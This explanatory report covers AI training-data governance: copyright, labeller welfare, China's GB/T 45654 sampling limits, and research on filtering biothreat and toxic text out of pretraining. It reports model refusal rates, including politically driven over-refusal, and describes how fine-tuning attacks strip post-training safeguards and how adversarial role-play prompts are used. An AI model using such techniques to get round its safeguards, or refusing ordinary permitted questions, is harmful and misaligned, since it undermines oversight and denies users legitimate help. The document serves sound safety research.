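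Anthropic agreed to settle a copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By then, authors and publishers had claimed 91% of the books. The judge rejected objections that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

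Anthropic's settlement over pirated books penalizes the company for how it got the books and compensates rightsholders. It gives developers a strong reason to keep records of where their data came from. Buying the books instead would not change what a model learns from them, because a pirated copy contains the same words as a purchased one.

The settlement payment isn't a licence fee for training, either. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that buys one copy of each book may owe the authors nothing more. The approval didn't resolve that question, because a judge who approves a settlement decides only whether the deal is fair to the people it covers. Other courts don't have to follow Alsup. Two days after his ruling, another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case but suggested that training on books without permission would often be illegal. Copyright owners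 have brought dozens of such cases against AI companies.

### The people who label the data

Developers also rely on data workers, who label examples, rate a model's answers and mark harmful material. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported on workers in Kenya who did this for OpenAI through an outsourcing company, Sama. They read and labelled text including descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide, and took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Workers told the magazine that the job had left them mentally scarred and that the counselling was inadequate. Sama disputed this and said counselling was available.

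OpenAI wanted the labels for a tool that would detect toxic text and keep it away from ChatGPT's users. The labelling may well have made the product safer while harming the workers who did it. It is probably the clearest example of why fairness to workers and the safety of a model should be argued for separately.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include several large developers, has published guidelines for companies that buy labelling work. It asks companies to pay more than the local living wage, run a small pilot of each task first, choose suitable workers, give them tested instructions and keep a channel open for their questions. The pilot helps protect pay because workers on a fixed fee per item earn less per hour than planned if items take longer than the company estimated.

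It is hard to find out who follows the guidelines. They are voluntary, and the best-known account of a company adopting them is the Partnership's own, from 2022, about its work with DeepMind. Disclosure laws don't help much. California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose what types of labels a dataset has, but not who made them or what those workers earned. Sony did report what it paid the people in its FHIBE photos, which shows that a company can publish such figures.

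### Whether ethical sourcing makes a model safer

Openly licensed or public-domain text can still be harmful. A racist book from 1910 is in the public domain in the United States, and anyone can release abusive writing under a Creative Commons licence. Kandpal and colleagues therefore used separate software to remove toxic text from about a dozen of their sources, including the pre-1929 books. They also replaced email addresses and phone numbers in most of the data.

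Hernández-Cano and colleagues also filtered Apertus's general web text for toxicity, removing the most toxic 5% of documents in nine languages, although the data covers 1,811 languages. For the images and audio in Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues mostly relied on filtering by the datasets' publishers and did not scan comprehensively for sexual or violent content. An image dataset could pass every licence and opt-out check and still contain the kind of material that auditors found in LAION-5B.

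Ethical sourcing reduces copying, which harms authors and sometimes privacy. Fan and colleagues gave their models the openings of *New York Times* articles to see how much of the original they would reproduce. The longest copied passage was about 8% shorter for the model trained without opted-out text. That model was also slightly less accurate on factual questions about the news in those articles, answering 27.5% correctly instead of 28.9%.

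A change to the training method may do more to prevent word-for-word recall. Both versions of Apertus use "Goldfish loss", which skips randomly selected tokens when scoring the model's predictions, so the model is never trained to predict every token in a passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this effectively prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages that appeared 128 times in the training data. Developers could use the method just as well on unlicensed text.

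However, Fan and colleagues found that the model trained without opted-out sites was worse at recognising facts that someone had altered to deceive it, perhaps because its training data contained fewer newspaper articles. The result comes from a single small model, but failing to recognise false claims is a safety problem in a chatbot that people use for news or medical advice.

None of these studies measured whether ethically sourced data makes a model less likely to help with a crime or produce abuse. Fan and colleagues could have measured this, because they had two models that were identical except for the opted-out data, but they tested them only on knowledge and copying.

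## China's numerical limits on harmful training data

GB/T 45654-2025, a Chinese national standard for generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. It combines limits on harmful content with sourcing rules like those that Apertus and the Common Pile adopted voluntarily. Unlike Article 10 of the EU AI Act and the ISO/IEC 5259 series, it sets numerical limits, so one can calculate how much harmful material a dataset could contain and still pass.

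### From collection to training

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the rules in full as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). They require a developer to check a random sample from each source before collecting data from it. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer must sample the data again and drop any source that exceeds the limit. It must then filter the remaining data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and human checks.

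A source can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open-source dataset, and the choice can affect whether data passes. Suppose a dataset combines ten websites of equal size, nine clean and one with 30% harmful content. Checked as a single source, the dataset has 3% harmful content and passes. If the developer checks each website separately, the one with 30% harmful content fails. The standard also sets no minimum sample size for this check. With a sample of 100 items, a source with 8% harmful content would pass about 18% of the time.

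Developers must use several sources for each language and each type of data, such as text or images. If they use foreign data, they must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. The standard sets no ratio, and a dataset with no foreign data also passes. "Foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so the rule covers a lot of Chinese-language text from outside the mainland's censorship system. An earlier draft, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, required companies to add more foreign-language content.

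The rules on permission depend on where the data came from:

- For an open-source dataset, the developer follows the licence or gets separate authorisation.
- For data it collects itself, the developer keeps records and leaves out anything that others have refused to share, for instance through robots.txt. If a dataset consists of links, as LAION-5B does, the content behind them counts as the developer's own collection.
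- For purchased data, the developer needs a valid contract and evidence from the seller about the data's source, quality and safety.
- For users' conversations, the developer needs a record that the user agreed. Users must also have a convenient way to refuse, such as a setting no more than four clicks away.
- For personal information, the developer needs each person's consent or another basis in law.

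GB/T 45652, one of two companion standards, covers pretraining and fine-tuning data. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*, it requires every item to carry a record of its source, such as a web address. Fine-tuning examples written by an AI system must also include the model's version. With these records, a developer who discovers a bad source can find and remove everything that came from it.

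GB/T 45674 covers labelling, but the main standard already requires developers to train and test their labellers, and to have different people label and review the data. A reviewer must approve every label used for safety training. If a spot check of other labelled data finds any illegal content, the developer must discard the whole batch. The main standard's clauses on labellers don't cover pay or counselling, which the Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI mainly complained about.

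### The 31 risks

An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. The first 29 define "illegal and unhealthy" content. The last two concern services with higher safety requirements, such as medical advice.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography |
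| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region of origin, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of individual rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, invading privacy |
| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, content that cannot help the user |

Many of these risks would be on any country's list, but CSET (2025) describes an earlier draft of the standard as aimed mainly at content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power.

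The tests combine all these risks into one score, the share of acceptable items. A pornographic story, a leaked medical record and an essay against one-party rule can each count as one unacceptable item. Suppose 5% of a dataset is unacceptable, and two-fifths of that is political criticism. A developer who deletes only the criticism reduces the unacceptable share to about 3.1% but leaves in all the pornography, racism and private information. The final score doesn't show which kind of material the developer removed.

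None of the 31 listed risks explicitly mentions instructions for making weapons, although broad items such as endangering national security could cover them. The items on discrimination concern hostile content, so leaving an ethnic minority out of a dataset altogether would not count as a violation.

Some items are so broad that reviewers will disagree. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three legal experts judged 249 answers from AI models against Chinese requirements. Their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reviewers of training data may disagree even more about copyright. If they counted every web page copied without a licence as an infringement, hardly any web dataset would pass, so developers who do pass probably read the copyright item narrowly.

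### The two spot checks

A second appendix describes two tests that a dataset must pass after filtering. For each type of data, people check at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

The hand check therefore allows up to 160 unacceptable items in 4,000. The table shows the chance that a dataset passes the check, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes.

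| Unacceptable share of the dataset | Unacceptable items in a billion | Chance of passing the hand check |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 million | Over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 35 million | 96% |
| 4% | 40 million | 52% |
| 4.5% | 45 million | 7% |
| 5% | 50 million | 0.2% |

A sample of 4,000 is large enough to enforce a limit of about 4%. Lowering the limit would tighten the standard more than enlarging the sample would.

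The software check looks stricter, and with perfect software a dataset with 3% unacceptable content would fail it. Real software misses some bad items and wrongly flags some good ones. The share it flags is

$$f = ps + (1-p)r$$

where *p* is the true unacceptable share, *s* is the share of bad items it catches and *r* is the share of good items it flags by mistake. If *p* is 3%, *s* is 60% and *r* is 0.1%, the software flags 1.9% and the dataset passes.

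A worse problem arises if the developer uses the same software to filter the data and to test it. The software has already removed everything it can recognise, so the test finds almost nothing, however much the filter missed. The hand check is then the only real test. The standard suggests keywords and classifiers for both steps and does not require the developer to use different ones for each.

LAION's own classifier marked about 3% of the images in its LAION-5B dataset as unsafe, mostly because of pornography. If human reviewers had agreed with the classifier and found nothing else wrong, the dataset would have passed the hand check. It would have failed a software check using that classifier, because only about 97% of the images were acceptable.

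Even the stricter limit may not prevent most of the harm. Cutting the unsafe share of training images from 4% to 2% would lower unsafe outputs only from 25.1% to 23.4%, according to a curve that Friedrich and colleagues fitted to their image models. That is still well above the 16.6% with no unsafe training images. Their categories of unsafe content differ from China's, so this is only a rough guide.

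### Rare material

Spot checks are poor at finding rare items. If a flaw affects a share *p* of the data, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random items is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a flaw appears in one item per 100,000, a dataset of a billion items would contain 10,000 examples, but a check of 4,000 items would have about a 4% chance of including one. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 items to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

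Even if reviewers do see one, the dataset still passes as long as they find no more than 159 others. This matters most for material that is dangerous in small amounts, such as documents planted to change a model's behaviour. The standard deals with that threat separately, by requiring developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors.

Links to known child sexual abuse images were even rarer in LAION-5B. A random sample of 4,000 entries would have had about a 0.15% chance of including one, so no practical amount of sampling could have replaced hash matching.

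The standard's privacy test also samples at least 4,000 items, but a single violation fails the dataset. Every instance of personal information needs consent or another legal basis. If one item in 1,000 breaks this rule, the dataset fails 98% of the time. The check for pages whose owners have refused collection also allows no violations, but it covers only 100 items. If 1% of the collected pages had been refused, the check would miss them all 37% of the time.

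A regulator could therefore make the content test much more useful without requiring more work. For example, it could allow no confirmed abuse images while accepting a few rude comments. This would also show which risks the developer had dealt with.

### A voluntary standard that supports registration

The prefix GB/T means that a standard is recommended, not mandatory. *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), a catalogue entry, lists GB/T 45652 as a "National Standard (Recommended)". The main text of GB/T 45654 sets the 5% limit on sources, but the tests with the 96% and 98% thresholds are in an appendix marked "for reference", so a company could use a different test and still follow the main text.

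In practice, companies have a strong reason to use the tests. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require them to complete a safety assessment and register any public service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people before releasing it. The new standard is meant to support that registration. Its predecessor, the February 2024 technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (text from AGORA), was more explicit, requiring companies registering a service to assess themselves against it and submit a report. Companies had registered 663 models by 1 December 2025, according to Cui and colleagues.

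DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the standard. Their involvement makes it more likely that large developers can meet the thresholds, though it may also explain why the thresholds are fairly generous.

CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese developers are in "cutthroat competition" and release models quickly. Getting everyone's consent for personal information in a web-sized dataset, for instance, would be extremely slow. Outsiders also have trouble keeping track of the rules. China finished both companion standards in April 2025, but by December 2025 CSET had still not found a public copy of either final text.

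### What regulators have enforced

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which registers AI services, ran a campaign against AI misuse in 2025, before the standard took effect. Jiang (2025) reported in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* that the CAC had also removed more than 960,000 pieces of content by June. The CAC said that one developer, Baichuan, had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for web crawling.

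A second campaign began in April 2026, and its targets included the security of training datasets, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Launches Campaign to Rectify Improper AI Content Production* (2026). According to the CAC's first-phase results, published that July in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and taken down nine open-source datasets. Regulators in Zhejiang province had ordered companies to fix problems including unsafe training text. DeepSeek had added software to its data collection and preparation to detect suspicious examples.

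In September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that the services Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data as well as outputs.

These reports are evidence that Chinese regulators look at training data and that some companies have changed their practices, but they are weak evidence about the thresholds. The CAC's July report doesn't name the nine datasets, explain what was wrong with them, or give any company's score on the 96% or 98% test. The totals of 14,000 products and only nine datasets also suggest that regulators concentrate enforcement on what the public can see.

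### Testing the model as well

Besides limiting harmful training data, GB/T 45654 requires developers to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. People and software each check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable in each check. The test applies to the model's raw output, so a developer can't pass by adding a filter that blocks bad answers.

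A model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A developer who deleted every document on these subjects might pass the data tests, but the model would probably answer such questions badly.

Foreign models can pass similar tests. Cui and colleagues asked 20 models 2,303 questions in Chinese, and five of the 11 international models met the required level. Claude 4.5 gave acceptable answers 98.3% of the time and GPT-5.1 95.7%, compared with 98.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 86.4% for a small DeepSeek model. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably did not filter their training data to suit the Chinese government, so a model doesn't need such filtering to do well on these questions.

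The Chinese models did perform better on political questions and adversarial prompts. When Cui and colleagues told models to play a dangerous character and forbade them to refuse, the Chinese models gave acceptable answers 90.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the others. Cleaner pretraining data could explain this, but so could the safety fine-tuning that the standard also recommends.

### Whether the data rules change what models do

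Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics more often than American models do. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 such questions, repeating each one 100 times for most models. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American models at most 2.8%. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models, was the only one of them released before the 2023 rules took effect.

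Pan and Xu then asked the same questions in English. If a lack of uncensored Chinese text caused the refusals, they should mostly disappear in English. Refusal rates fell, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Training data therefore probably explains only part of the gap between the models. Pan and Xu do not claim that regulation caused the rest, and all the models they tested came out before GB/T 45654 took effect.

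Chinese models also gave inaccurate answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in that comparison. Pan and Xu note that such errors can come from deliberate filtering or from gaps in what a model has learned. If gaps are the cause, removing "unhealthy" political text may make a model less truthful, even though the standard also lists false information as a risk.

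In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared responses to political requests that differed only in the country named. Chinese models refused much more often when a request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or imaginary place. They also resisted helping to organise peaceful rallies in support of the government. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain why a model would help organise a rally abroad but refuse to help with one in China. Post-training or a filter on the finished service is a more plausible explanation.

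The best evidence that political training data matters comes from a study that added text instead of removing it. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, matched text from state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. They then continued pretraining Llama 2, an American model, on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

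A filter that removes criticism could have a similar effect by changing the proportions of the remaining data. If state media supplies 24% of the documents about a political leader and a filter deletes a third of the others, state media's share rises to about 32%. No one has yet tested this by training two otherwise identical models, one on data filtered to the Chinese standard and one on the unfiltered data. The same experiment could measure whether the filter makes a model less likely to produce pornography, reveal private information or insult minorities.

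## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Researchers have tested filtering text related to biological weapons out of training data. They trained one model on the unfiltered text and others on the filtered text, then compared the models' knowledge.

Removing dangerous knowledge from training data matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous questions and watch for misuse. Someone who downloads a model can remove these safeguards, so it would be better if the model had never learned the dangerous knowledge.

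### The Deep Ignorance filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter to remove published biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, which they used as a proxy for truly dangerous knowledge.

The first stage is a keyword filter, which takes little compute. To build the keyword list, a language model processed 15,231 papers on the target subjects and extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. After some checks, 6,178 terms remained. Any document with at least two of them goes to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which assesses the whole text. A news report about a coronavirus vaccine might contain two listed terms but nothing useful to an attacker, and the classifier can keep it in the training data.

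The keyword list flagged 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents. In the "strong" version of the filter, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted all the flagged documents, about 34.5 million. Building both stages and running them on all the data would add 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model.

The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. On labelled test documents, the keyword list caught 98% of those on the target subjects, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were about those subjects. That proportion was probably much lower in the pretraining data. When the researchers added the classifier and removed only the flagged documents it rated more likely than not to be on target, the filter removed 0.94% of documents, or about one in nine of those the list had flagged. A random sample of the list includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated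 vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so the strong filter must have deleted many documents about ordinary medicine.

The list also missed some of the target material. If the 0.94% figure is about right and the list catches 98% of relevant web pages too, nearly 80,000 relevant documents stayed in the data.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of richer material, including scientific papers. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to measure harmless knowledge related to weapons.

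The test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which they never showed the model the options together, and instead measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

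| Filter | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

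The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but scored roughly ten points above chance when they could see them, perhaps because they had learned some tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. They still scored almost ten points below the unfiltered model after extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

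General ability hardly changed. The higher averages in the last two rows come mostly from a single reading test, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore than suppressed knowledge

Developers add most safeguards after pretraining, when the model already has the knowledge. They can train it to refuse certain questions, or use a method such as circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. These methods mostly leave the facts stored in the parameters, and a small amount of fine-tuning is often enough to recover them. If the model never learned the facts, an attacker has to find documents that contain them and teach them to the model from scratch.

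O'Brien and colleagues have good evidence for this explanation. They fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to the hazardous subjects. The model protected by circuit breaking quickly recovered its score on the hazard questions, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. The filtered models' scores did not change.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the hazardous subjects. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters). The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after pretraining. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's.

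The computing time is still small in absolute terms. Each of these runs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a determined attacker could keep training. The researchers think good data would be harder to get than computing time, since WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. But nobody knows how much data an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

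The researchers also had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect biology and added the results to the training data. This did not help, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard questions, possibly because even false biology made them more familiar with the subject.

### What filtering does not prevent

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models answered these well. Circuit breaking made a model worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. However, no defence or combination of defences in the study withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information.

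The experiment also has a narrow scope. Its multiple-choice questions test knowledge of facts, but making a weapon also takes planning and laboratory skill. The models handled only text, were not trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. A more capable model might work out missing facts from general chemistry and biology, as a reader objected when O'Brien announced the results online.

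A year later, O'Brien (2026) worried that the paper had painted "a too rosy picture" and that companies were treating filtering as a complete solution. In 2025 the researchers had played down the problem of users giving a filtered model dangerous documents, arguing that anyone who could find such a document could read it without a model's help. O'Brien no longer finds this convincing, because AI agents now do long technical tasks even for people who already know the subject. For open-weight models, O'Brien wants developers to invest in methods that also stop a model from learning the dangerous knowledge later or reasoning about it.

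Filtering also seems to work much better on precise facts than on tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without specialist knowledge.

### Removing words instead of documents

Dangerous knowledge may take up only a few sentences of a long document. Filtering whole documents means either keeping those sentences or discarding everything around them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

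If an article about a hydroponic farm mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in one sentence, a token filter can hide those words and leave the rest. Rathi and Radford tried two ways to do this. In "loss masking", the medical words stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. (Apertus's Goldfish loss works similarly, but skips tokens at random.) "Removal" also replaces the words with a blank marker, so they never reach the model.

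They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect of filtering by how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For the largest models, the ordinary model needed less than 1/7,000 of the filtered model's training computation with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both methods worked better as the models got larger.

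The largest models trained on filtered data scored around chance on questions from two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but had no noticeable effect on other subjects. For the same loss of medical ability, it lowered biology scores less than document filtering did.

After a little training to refuse medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering learned the distinction poorly and refused many ordinary questions too. But filtered models were poor at distinguishing medical fields, so a developer probably couldn't train one to refuse questions about infectious disease and answer those about neurology.

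These results depend on good labels. The classifier disagreed with the researchers' own labels on 11% of tokens, and adding a few more errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text can compensate, but it somewhat impairs everything else the model learns. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

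### Training against the removed text

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also chose medicine as the unwanted subject and filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. They then used some of the removed documents during pretraining, adjusting the model at regular intervals to make it worse at predicting them.

The table compares models with about a billion parameters. "Added loss" is how much worse each model was at predicting correct answers than a model trained on all the data, unfiltered. The last column shows how many tokens of medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered model.

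| Method | Added loss, medicine | Added loss, biology | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 100,000 tokens |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 230,000 tokens |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 4.69 | 1.13 | 150,000 tokens |
| Document filtering plus suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2,090,000 tokens |

Suppression during pretraining made the model about 20 times harder to retrain than document filtering alone. It was also the most selective method, harming biology about a seventh as much as medicine, compared with about a third as much for document and token filtering. On medical exam questions, however, suppression's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest fine-tuning run.

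All these amounts are small. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, while O'Brien and colleagues' models had resisted 300 million. Different goals may explain much of the contrast. Predicting medical articles depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model learns quickly, while answering the hazard questions requires specific facts. The 300-million-token figure from one experiment is therefore not a general measure of how long the effect of filtering lasts.

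### How developers use filtering

Anthropic published its own experiment in August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on what remained. Accuracy on hazard questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of other abilities. Because guessing scores 25%, they describe this as a reduction of a third:

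$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 33\%$$

By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter removed 42% of the above-chance score when the answer options were shown and all of it when they were hidden. Both filters lowered the score, but Anthropic's drop of 2.9 points is modest. Stricter filtering would have lowered the hazard score further, but it would also have weakened the model, mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

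For biological models, which work with proteins or DNA, filtering is already the usual safeguard, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. There is much less evidence on how well filtering resists fine-tuning in these models than in language models.

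In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied the idea to hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model that it planned to release with open weights. It removed material on cyberattacks and cybersecurity from the training data and from the practice tasks used in post-training, but kept general coding. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but still did better than its predecessor. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, so it may be much harder to filter out than facts about viruses.

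Other developers have done less. Reflection AI, an American company, filtered sexual content and personal data from the training text of Beam, its first open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defers filters for specific harms to future training, although the company did test the finished model's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but that none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. OpenAI's later summary for GPT-6 Astra is no more specific.

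### Whether a standard could require it

A standard that required filtering would need a definition of dangerous knowledge, and the experiments don't provide one. O'Brien and colleagues took their target from an existing test and deliberately left others to decide where to draw the line. This is hard because a paper on how a virus spreads can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. Individual developers have a commercial reason to define the danger narrowly, and a general standards committee is unlikely to include enough biosecurity experts. A specialist public body would probably define it better.

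That body couldn't simply publish its list, because a list of truly dangerous topics might help attackers work out what to look for. *Deep Ignorance*, a project summary by EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the work, explains that the researchers could be fairly open about their data because the knowledge was only a proxy for the dangerous kind. Hash matching, which LAION used to find known abuse images without opening them, would not help, because dangerous knowledge can appear in any wording. The public body could instead give developers a trained classifier in confidence, but this would be awkward for open projects that publish their whole training process.

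An inspector would also have to check that the filter works. A spot check of a few thousand random documents, like the one in China's standard, would reveal little because hazardous text is so rare. Testing the filter on labelled examples is better but can mislead. Anthropic's most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a large model following written rules. When Chen and colleagues used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazard questions, not lower. Real web pages apparently differed too much from the artificial documents.

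The surest check is to test the trained model. An assessor could ask it questions about hazardous topics, then measure how much fine-tuning it takes to raise its score. The questions would have to be secret, or a developer could remove only the text that answers them. Comparing the model with an unfiltered one would show the filter's effect, but would require training a second model. O'Brien and colleagues had a pretraining budget of $476,000 for their whole set of small models, and a second frontier model would cost far more. Developers could instead train two small models, one on a sample of the filtered data and one on a sample of the unfiltered data, although the results might not carry over exactly to the full-size model.

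Any of these methods would make models somewhat less useful for legitimate biology. The average scores in the experiments may understate the loss, because they are a poor measure of how well a model helps a virologist with specialised work. Developers of closed models can limit the damage. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users, and found that a developer could add the missing knowledge back fairly efficiently. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users' models access to a restricted database. Neither option works for an open-weight model, because anyone can download a version released for vaccine researchers.

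A basic filter uses less than 1% of training computation, which is light enough to require of any developer that plans to release a capable open-weight model. But meeting that requirement should not count as proof that a model is safe to release, because filtering training data does not affect information that users supply themselves.

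## Removing toxic text and text about misbehaving AI

Developers were filtering offensive language out of training data years before anyone tried to remove biology relevant to weapons, but the results have been much more mixed. Some filters deleted harmless writing by and about minorities. In some experiments, models trained on the cleanest text were harder to detoxify, or more likely to help with harmful requests, than models trained on more toxic text.

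### The C4 blocklist

Several early language models, including T5, were trained on C4, a cleaned copy of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. C4's creators deleted every page containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was first made to keep words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It includes "sex", so a single use of that word got a page deleted.

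In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined what the word list had removed from C4. The list cut the number of pages by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but the number of tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. It presumably removed long pages more often because they have more chances to contain a listed word.

When the researchers grouped 100,000 deleted pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample the researchers read, 22% of the deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage.

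They also estimated which variety of English each page was written in, using a statistical model built from 60 million tweets.

| Variety of English | Pages the blocklist removed | Share of the final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

The crawl and the other filters caused most of the shortage. These figures imply that African American English would have made up only about 0.11% of C4 without the blocklist, which removed two-fifths of that text. A model built from tweets may misclassify the dialect of longer web pages.

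As C4 shows, a content filter can make a dataset less representative without mentioning any group, if it deletes harmless pages at different rates for different groups. China's standard suggests keywords as one way to filter training data, so a developer could follow the standard using a blocklist much like C4's. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists at all, partly because the lists also miss hateful writing that contains no rude words.

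### Detoxified models and minority dialects

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested whether making a model less toxic makes it worse for some users. They detoxified GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in four ways. One relied only on the choice of training data, continuing the model's training on non-toxic comments alone. The other three used a classifier or a second language model to steer the output away from toxicity or to pick the least toxic of ten attempts.

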